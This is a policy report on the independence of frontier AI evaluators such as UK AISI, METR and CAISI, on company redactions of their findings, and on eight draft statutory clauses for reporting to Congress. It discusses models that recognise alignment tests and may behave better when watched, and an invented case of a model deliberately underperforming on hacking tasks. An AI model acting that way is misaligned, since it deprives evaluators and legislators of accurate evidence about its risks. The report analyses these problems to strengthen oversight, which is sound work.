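In December 2026 the institute published a finding that weakens its own evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. These evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it a chance to deceive them.

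The figure does not show that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it behaved any differently as a result. But a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, and evaluators would then learn little about its usual behavior.

Suppose evaluators run 1,000 scenarios and the model behaves well in all of them. If the scenarios were a fair sample of real use, the evaluators could be 95 percent confident that the model misbehaves less than about 0.3 percent of the time. But if its output mentioned that it might be in a test in 960 of the scenarios, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't mention this. Good behavior in all 40 is compatible, at the same confidence level, with a misbehavior rate as high as about 7 percent. Even those 40 may mislead, because a model might suspect a test without mentioning it.

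A model's suspicion that it is being tested is less of a problem for tests of ability. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, whatever it suspected at the time. Evaluators learn less from a failure, since the model may not have tried.

The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews, warned that frontier models increasingly recognize tests and adjust their behavior. The experts disagreed about whether scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior still provide useful evidence. Evaluators can also watch what models do in real use, read their written reasoning or examine their internal activity, but the study identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

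A nuclear laboratory director who found something similar would have to report it, because the stockpile law requires directors to discuss anything that harms their ability to assess the stockpile accurately. The British institute reported it voluntarily, which is good evidence of its candor, since an evaluator has an interest in making its tests look reliable.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

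METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about seven times CAISI's yearly budget, so no company can easily cut off its funding.

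Companies had more control over METR's earlier reports. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could "review and edit the text" of the summary, which METR then approved. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

Anthropic announced better terms on October 15, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as its own risk team. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four groups.

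| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to that of employees | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | The groups publish independently |
| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

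Anthropic's written terms look stronger. OpenAI's word "confidential" could describe almost anything inside an AI company, whereas Anthropic's "narrow" at least implies a limit. OpenAI can only request a delay, but a group that hopes to keep its access may find it hard to refuse. A few months can be long enough for the company to release the model and start replacing it. OpenAI's advantage is that it has four groups of evaluators, which are less likely than one to miss a problem. Anthropic has other evaluators besides METR, but they have less access and more limited rights to publish.

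### The redacted assessment

On November 5, 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could decline individual requests, as Brinsa noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

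Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
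| Other reasonable ways to analyze it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. It had the right to redact anything non-public, whereas the terms announced in October allow only "narrow" redactions. METR started work two months before that announcement, so the assessment may not show how the new terms will work.

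METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than undisclosed editing, because readers know where the gaps are.

They can also learn something from METR's record of criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that a February report by the company did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review in the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public.

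The review also shows how access can reveal what a public statement leaves out. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, in the private version the company put its central estimate just below double and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may have been accurate, but an outsider without the private version could not have known how close the estimate was to double.

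Readers can therefore be fairly confident that METR reported what it believed, but it is harder to judge whether METR was right. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous, so another honest expert might have reached a different conclusion. The public figures make some acceleration likely, but at the bottom of the range, 1.1 times, it would be barely noticeable.

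Predictions have even weaker support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the report to mean that no bottleneck was preventing further acceleration, but complained that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Without that analysis, readers have little basis for judging whether the pace will continue.

Redactions do not have to do this much damage. After METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had removed and said that none of it affected the conclusions.

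Anthropic's response is less reassuring than it looks. White (2026) wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR. An admission is usually more credible when it hurts the person making it, but this one could both hurt and help Anthropic, because fast progress alarms legislators and may please investors.

Before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on "opaque judgment". If METR's staff later changed their minds or left, nobody else could repeat the assessment's reasoning from its published text.

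A House of Commons committee has tried to get the missing evidence. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full report on November 27. White refused on December 4, accepting that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

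The argument about competitors does not answer Byrne's second request well, because a committee that kept the report secret would not be helping them. The stockpile law makes the same compromise by giving Congress the full assessments while keeping them secret from the public. Parliamentary committees can formally demand papers, but they have little power to punish a foreign company that refuses. Mowshowitz wanted the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and a subpoena from Congress would be a more serious threat to a company based in San Francisco.

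### Custom and contract

British ministers could quickly and legally end the institute's custom of publishing. If people noticed, Members of Parliament would ask questions, and researchers who had joined the institute to do public work might leave. But ministers could limit the political damage by withholding one report at a time, because few people would notice the absence of a report they hadn't known about.

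An evaluator could sue to enforce its contract, but a lawsuit would be slow, and a nonprofit that receives no fee would struggle to show how much money it had lost. The company controls the accounts and computers the evaluator needs, so it could cut off access immediately and argue about the notice period later. It could also let the contract expire, or answer fewer questions without breaching it.

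The company would mainly risk its reputation. Anthropic has publicly promised access, and METR could announce that it had lost that access. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent evaluators. But a company could replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one and still keep that pledge. OpenAI could drop one of its four groups and still point to the other three, although the dropped group would be free to complain.

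An evaluator can also withdraw. METR doesn't need the companies' money, so it could refuse to sign a report that a company had redacted too heavily. Civil servants at the AI Security Institute can resign individually, but the institute itself cannot leave the government.

The two arrangements partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A British minister has no authority over METR, and Anthropic cannot stop UK AISI from publishing tests of a publicly available model. But before a model's release, both evaluators need the company's permission to access it, and the company could refuse both at once.

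## What a similar reporting law for AI evaluators would contain

The experts described so far work under very different rules once they have finished a report.

| Expert | Who can remove the head | Who receives the findings | May superiors alter them? | What happens if someone holds them back | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear laboratory directors | The contractor that runs the laboratory | The Secretaries, the President, then Congress | No, but they may add comments | The directors must brief Congress | Nothing from the reports themselves |
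| Pentagon testing director | The President, who must tell Congress why | Congress and the Secretary of Defense at the same time | They may comment, but the director sends the report | No set consequence | An unclassified version, though the office took its reports offline in 2026 |
| Medicare's chief actuary in 2003 | His superiors, for cause | His superiors, and Congress if they allowed it | No clear rule | GAO could declare the superior's pay illegal | The estimate, after the vote |
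| CAISI | The administration, at any time | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | No rule against it | Nothing | Some reports, many of them on Chinese models |
| UK AISI | The government | Ministers | No law against it | Members of Parliament can ask questions | Regular reports |
| METR at Anthropic | Nobody at Anthropic, though it can end METR's access | Anthropic, then the public | Anthropic may require narrow redactions | METR can say so publicly | A report that discloses its redactions |

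None of these arrangements would suit government AI evaluators without changes. The nuclear directors have the strongest guarantee that Congress will read their own words, but the public can't read them. The testing director can report to Congress without waiting for a superior, but the defense secretary still cut most of the office's staff. METR can at least tell readers that a company has removed something, and that practice would be easy to copy.

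### Eight draft clauses

The eight clauses below are original to this report, and no member of Congress has proposed them. They assume a federal evaluation center led by a Director who answers to the Commerce Secretary. CAISI could be that center if it had a proper legal basis. A "covered model" is a frontier model above a size that Congress would set.

The clauses could go into any of the main bills before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system, and would let the government block dangerous models. Don Beyer, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, said in November that the sponsors were still seeking comments on its text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,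 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Under the draft, the Director only reports. If Congress creates a power to block models, it should give that power to the Secretary, because voters can hold an administration responsible for how the Secretary uses it.

> **1. Named author.** The Director shall sign a report on each covered model, giving a personal judgment on whether the model is above or below a danger threshold. The Director may answer "undetermined" but shall then name the tests that would settle the question. The report shall state the result and its uncertainty. The Secretary shall publish each threshold 90 days before it applies. For a year after a threshold changes, the Director shall also report results against the old one.

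A signature makes one person's reputation depend on the answer, as it does for the nuclear directors. The three possible verdicts come from a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) for research centers to assess models for the National Security Agency. Without a middle verdict, a Director with unclear evidence would have to overstate it one way or the other.

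A timid Director could answer "undetermined" to avoid making a judgment, so the clause requires some work from a Director who gives that answer. The stockpile law similarly requires a director who wants a nuclear test to identify the specific test.

> **2. Access.** At least 30 days before releasing a covered model or using it widely inside the company, the developer shall give the Director the model, a version of it without safeguards, and the developer's own test records. A developer that refuses may not release the model until 30 days after it complies.

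In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders that companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI 2026). The groups also complained that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents with unreleased models, which is why the clause covers use inside the company. SAFE would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies. That would probably be better, because they wouldn't have to wait for a company to hand anything over.

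The Secretary would have to enforce this clause in court, and a Secretary friendly with the company might not bother. The Director could still tell Congress about the refusal.

> **3. Outside challenge.** A red team shall review every assessment. At least half its members shall come from outside both the center and the developer. The team shall have its own budget and may run its own tests. The center shall keep all test logs, and the Director shall attach the red team's findings in full.

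This is stricter than the nuclear version, which gives red teams no budget of their own and lets the director summarize their findings, even though a director who disagrees with the findings is a poor choice to summarize them.

> **4. Weakened tests.** The report shall describe anything that made the assessment less reliable, including insufficient access, time, staff or computing power, and signs that the model treated the assessment as a test. This also includes any request by an official or the developer to change a finding.

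The first part adapts the stockpile law's duty to disclose obstacles. This duty matters more for AI because a model, unlike a warhead, can notice that it is being inspected. In 96 percent of cases, a recent Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The last sentence addresses a gap in the stockpile law, which does not stop officials from arguing over drafts. Putting every request on the record should not discourage useful corrections, though officials may object that it would. An official who spots an arithmetical error has no reason to mind being credited with it in the report. The provision's main weakness is that officials can hint at a change without explicitly requesting it.

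> **5. Unaltered transmission.** The Director shall send the signed report to the Secretary and, on the same day, a sealed copy to the Comptroller General. Within five days the Secretary shall send the report unchanged to the President and to the commerce and intelligence committees of Congress. The Secretary may attach comments.

GAO, which the Comptroller General heads, could compare the two versions without relying on the Director to complain. It would open the copy only after the five days, so the President would still have the first chance to read the report. This should weaken the constitutional objection that Congress is going around the President.

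> **6. Fallback briefing.** If the committees have not received the report within five days, the Director shall brief them within three more days and give them the text. If the Director cannot, the red team leader shall.

The nuclear directors' fallback briefing does not clearly entitle Congress to the text of their reports. The substitute is needed because a dismissed Director would probably lose access to classified information and could not lawfully discuss much of the report.

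> **7. Protection and remedy.** No one may prevent the Director, the center's staff or the red team from giving professional views to the President or Congress, or threaten or punish them for having done so. The government may not pay the salary of an official who breaks this rule. A person who suffers a reprisal may ask a federal court for compensation and for a hearing within 14 days. Staff may also ask for reinstatement. If the Director leaves office for any reason before Congress receives a signed report, the Comptroller General shall give the committees the sealed copy within one day.

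The stockpile law's protection clause provides no remedy and protects only the most senior people. The version for AI evaluators makes the salary ban permanent, extends the protection to junior staff, and explicitly covers reprisals after a report is made. It is unclear whether the present clause covers such reprisals.

The last sentence is probably the most useful part. Congress gets the report whether the President fired the Director or the Director retired, so nobody has to prove a motive. An official who wants to suppress a finding therefore gains nothing by dismissing its author.

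> **8. Public summary.** The Director shall sign an unclassified summary together with the report. It shall state the judgment, the result, the uncertainty and whether the red team agreed. The center shall publish it no later than the day the developer releases the model. The Secretary may remove only details that are secret or would help an attacker, and shall mark each removal. The red team shall state whether the removals affect the conclusion.

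Public reporting would depart furthest from the stockpile law, which keeps everything secret partly so that experts will feel free to report bad news. A Director who knows that a verdict will move a company's share price may be tempted to soften it. But businesses and hospitals have to decide whether to use these AI models, while nobody outside the government has to decide whether to use a W88 warhead. Congress already requires the nuclear directors to give an unclassified warning when a regulation threatens their work.

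### An invented dispute

Suppose a company wants to release a model on day 30. The center gives the model 265 pass-or-fail hacking tasks. It completes 122, or 46 percent, which is below the danger threshold of 50 percent. The uncertainty from chance alone is about 6 points at the usual 95 percent confidence level, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 52 percent.

Officials want the center to call the model safe, and they can point out that the best estimate is under the threshold. If the test measures what it should and nobody knows anything else about the model, the chance that its true score is 50 or more is only about one in ten.

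The result is less reassuring under the nuclear laboratories' method. The 4-point margin divided by the 6-point uncertainty is about 0.7, and a nuclear designer would want a ratio well above 1.

The center could reduce the uncertainty to 4 points by using about 600 tasks instead of 265. If the score stayed at 46, the top of the range would then be 50. But at the same pace, 600 tasks would take about 27 days instead of 12, and the company has a launch planned.

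| Day | What happens | What the draft does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company hands over the model | The access clause also gives the center a version without safeguards |
| 12 | The center finishes the test, with a score of 46 | The Secretary had to publish the threshold months earlier and cannot move it now |
| 15 | A senior official phones the Director and asks for the word "safe" | The Director must record the request in the report |
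| 18 | The red team finds that the model often mentioned being in a test | The report must include this finding in full |
| 20 | The Director signs a verdict of "undetermined" and asks for the longer test | The sealed copy goes to the Comptroller General |
| 25 | The Secretary has still not sent the report to Congress | The deadline passes, and the duty to brief Congress begins |
| 26 | The President dismisses the Director, citing poor management | The Comptroller General has one day to give Congress the sealed copy |
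| 28 | The administration tells the committees that the matter is closed | The red team's leader must brief them by the end of the day |
| 30 | The company releases the model | The center must publish the summary that the Director signed |

The red team's discovery on day 18 matters more than the arithmetic. The 6-point figure accounts only for chance in which tasks the center chose. If the model was deliberately underperforming, its real ability could be well above 52, and another 335 tasks of the same kind would not reveal it.

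The Secretary could have lawfully sent the report on time with a note explaining why a score of 46 was good enough. Congress would then have had both opinions and could have asked about each. The draft prohibits the Secretary only from presenting the political judgment as the Director's technical one.

The reporting law would not prevent the release. In this scenario, the company sells the model on schedule, and the Director is out of a job. Congress has the evidence and might hold a hearing if it is in session.

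### Pressure that the draft would not stop

The draft's largest gap is funding. The following year, the administration could ask Congress for only half the center's budget and say that it was eliminating duplication. The draft would require the Director to report a staff shortage, but the Pentagon's testing office lost most of its staff even though the law required that it have enough.

The President could also choose a more agreeable Director, who might sincerely believe that 46 was safe. No reporting rule can or should prevent that. The red team's attached findings would then be the main safeguard, if its members had not been replaced too.

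Officials could raise the threshold for the next model. If they raised it to 55, a score of 46 with an uncertainty of 6 would appear to leave a comfortable margin, 1.5 times the uncertainty. Sandia's director raised the same concern about warheads in 2010. The draft requires the Director to report against both the old and new thresholds for a year, so Congress would at least see the change.

Pressure is hardest to detect when it acts before anyone has written anything. Even if nobody phones on day 15, a Director who already knows what the Secretary wants might write "below the threshold, with some uncertainty". Everyone could then comply with every clause, and Congress would receive a softened report, unaltered and on time. The draft law can make it more likely that the red team, or a junior analyst who feels protected, will object, but a cautious person may still stay silent.

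### Reports that arrive in time

Nuclear directors can report yearly on warheads that have been in service for 40 years, but a yearly letter on AI would often describe models that companies had already replaced. The stockpile law's rule on urgent reports is a better template because a discovery triggers the report, and officials then have 10 days to pass it on. The draft likewise ties each report to a particular AI model rather than to a date in December.

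Anthropic's draft bill would require even faster reporting in some cases. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But this rule would cover only risks of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An "undetermined" score of 46 would hardly count as imminent, so evaluators might never have to report it under that rule. A law could combine the two rules, requiring a 72-hour warning for emergencies and an ordinary report for everything else.

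The Los Alamos assessment takes more than a year. An AI center would have perhaps three weeks, so its reports will be less thorough and more often wrong. A short yearly report could partly make up for this by describing how well the tests themselves were still working. It could also state whether confidence in them had risen or fallen, as the commander of Strategic Command does for each weapon type.

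A developer might also release a modest model, receive a good report and then improve the model month by month. Congress would need to define how large an improvement counts as a new model, and companies would probably keep each improvement just below that threshold. An urgent-report rule would help, because the center could report a dangerous new ability whenever it found one.

Congress could bring the reporting rules into force long before the rest of an AI law. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of SAFE's measures would not take effect for 18 months, by which time today's frontier models will be old. A regulator needs time to hire inspectors and write standards, but a rule barring the Secretary from rewriting the evaluators' reports requires no such preparation and could apply to CAISI's existing work the day the President signed it.

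### Private models and borrowed access

Unlike warheads, most frontier models belong to companies, which have legitimate secrets to protect. A leak of a model's weights could cost its owner billions of dollars and give the model to a rival government.

Private ownership has not stopped governments from requiring tests in other industries. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that aircraft manufacturers must go through independent certification and that drug companies cannot certify their own drugs as safe and effective. Security is a better objection, and the answer is to test the model on the developer's premises or on computers as well protected as the developer's.

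The law could not reach a foreign company that kept its model abroad. If the company published the weights, the center could download them, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. If it instead sold access from abroad, the center could test only the version available to any customer, with its safeguards in place.

Anthropic's draft would allow AI companies to pay the independent evaluators who assess them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This condition offers limited protection, because an evaluator who receives the same fee for any verdict still knows that the company can hire someone else next time.

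### A threshold without a tradition

The military requires a warhead to produce a certain yield after surviving certain conditions, and it can explain why. Nobody has an equally settled account of what score shows that a model is too dangerous to release. In the invented dispute, a skeptic could fairly ask why the threshold was 50 and not 40 or 60, and whether success at hacking tasks in a laboratory predicts attacks on a real hospital.

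Congress should probably protect evaluators' right to report without waiting for a good standard to report against. Agreed standards limit how far an official can bend a result, so evaluators need more protection while the standards are loose. The nuclear directors do not have a purely mechanical standard either, since the laboratories' weapons chiefs did not specify how far a margin must exceed its uncertainty.

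Because there is no standard, a verdict alone would imply more precision than the science supports, so the draft requires the Director to include the figures and their uncertainty. A Director might reasonably also describe what the model did, for example that it broke into a simulated company network in six hours. Members of Congress would probably learn more from that than from the number 46.

The draft lets the Secretary set the threshold because how much danger the country should accept is a political question. Deciding whether a particular model has crossed that threshold is a technical matter for the Director. The present executive order blurs this division by giving the NSA director a part in both decisions.

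### Finding enough rivals

AI evaluation has no pair of rivals like Livermore and Los Alamos. An outside red team would have to come from a handful of groups such as METR and Apollo Research, from universities, or from the AI companies, which have a stake in one another's results.

UK AISI could supply some of the members. It has already published a joint assessment with CAISI, and American officials cannot fire British civil servants. British members might have trouble getting access to classified American material, but they could do much of the technical work without it. The British government might also not want to quarrel with the American government over one model.

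The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would address the shortage more directly. A federal body would accredit private evaluators, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and assign an evaluator to each audit so that the company could not choose its own. Assigning evaluators is a good idea for the draft's red teams too. Companies still usually choose their own evaluators. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors, and a company that hires its auditor can usually replace it.

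An official who controlled a clearinghouse's assignments could send problematic models to lenient evaluators. Choosing randomly among qualified evaluators would prevent most of that. The fees are a harder problem, because companies that expect bad results have the least reason to opt in.

### Civil servants, contractors and a National AI Laboratory

The President can remove CAISI's head more easily than the director of Los Alamos, who works for a contractor. Congress has also lost its traditional remedy, which was to limit the grounds for removing an official. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* and strike down the limits on removing members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably cannot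 protect members of similar commissions that wield executive power.

The Court did not rule on job protections for "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a department head. The Director in the draft would probably be one. Ordinary civil servants' job protections may also be in doubt, according to the Congressional Research Service. Courts might therefore uphold a fixed term for the Director, but Congress could not be sure they would.

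This is why the draft gives the Director compensation rather than reinstatement, and relies mainly on deadlines and sealed copies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies work. A duty to deliver a report within five days looks much more like one of those rules than like a limit on the President's power to fire people.

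The Director's position is also easier to defend because the Director cannot block a model and enforcement is left to the Secretary. The Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties". A Director who only measures and reports does little of that, although the right to demand a model from a company comes close.

Congress could make the Director's appointment subject to Senate confirmation, which the Constitution allows for inferior officers. A President who fired the Director would then need the Senate's approval for a successor. But an acting head can fill the job for months, as one has at CAISI since July.

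A contractor-run laboratory would avoid some of these problems. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory as a federally funded research and development center, the same type of institution as Los Alamos. The contractor would employ the director, so the President could not simply dismiss him or her. Federal rules require such centers to operate in the public interest, without organizational conflicts of interest, and to be run as an autonomous organization or a separate unit of a larger one. The freedom to publish might also attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of AI companies.

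The government would still have plenty of influence over the laboratory. A sponsoring agreement must be renewed at least every five years, and the laboratory would get its work through contracts with agencies, which would determine its priorities. The proposal cites experts who think a sponsor should set "the what" and leave "the how" to the laboratory. That is sensible for research, but in evaluation it would let the sponsor decide which models to test. The federation also mentions worries about micromanagement at the Energy Department's own centers.

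The Pentagon's testing office shows the risk of relying on contractors. It lost its contractors within seven days, and firing hundreds of civil servants would probably have taken longer. A National AI Laboratory that only evaluated models would lack the bargaining power that the nuclear laboratories get from maintaining the weapons.

The full version of the laboratory would work on technical standards, export controls and AI research as well as evaluation, so the Commerce Department would lose something useful by closing it. But the proposal also expects the laboratory to promote American AI abroad, and a laboratory that helps to sell a product should not be the only one testing it. If Congress sets up the laboratory, it should assign export promotion to another organization, even though that would make the laboratory a little easier to cut.

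The federation's more recent proposal would use existing defense research centers, which is quicker than creating a new one. The proposal's estimated cost is $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards, for about 15 to 30 evaluations a year initially. That is reasonable compared with CAISI's $10 million, given how little CAISI can do with that amount. But the Defense Department sponsors these centers, so their evaluators would depend on a department that cut its own testing office.

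The main reasons to use a laboratory are therefore talent and scale. A laboratory would need the eight clauses as much as CAISI does, with small changes. The protection clause would have to cover contractors' employees, whom the existing salary ban probably leaves out, and forbid the government from canceling or withholding the contract in retaliation. The sealed copy would have to go to Congress if the contractor removed the director or lost the contract.

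The federation still expects CAISI to supply the government expertise needed to judge the laboratory's work. A Secretary who could not pressure the laboratory might therefore ask CAISI to write a dismissive review. Congress should protect both, and has good reason to start with CAISI because it is already testing models.
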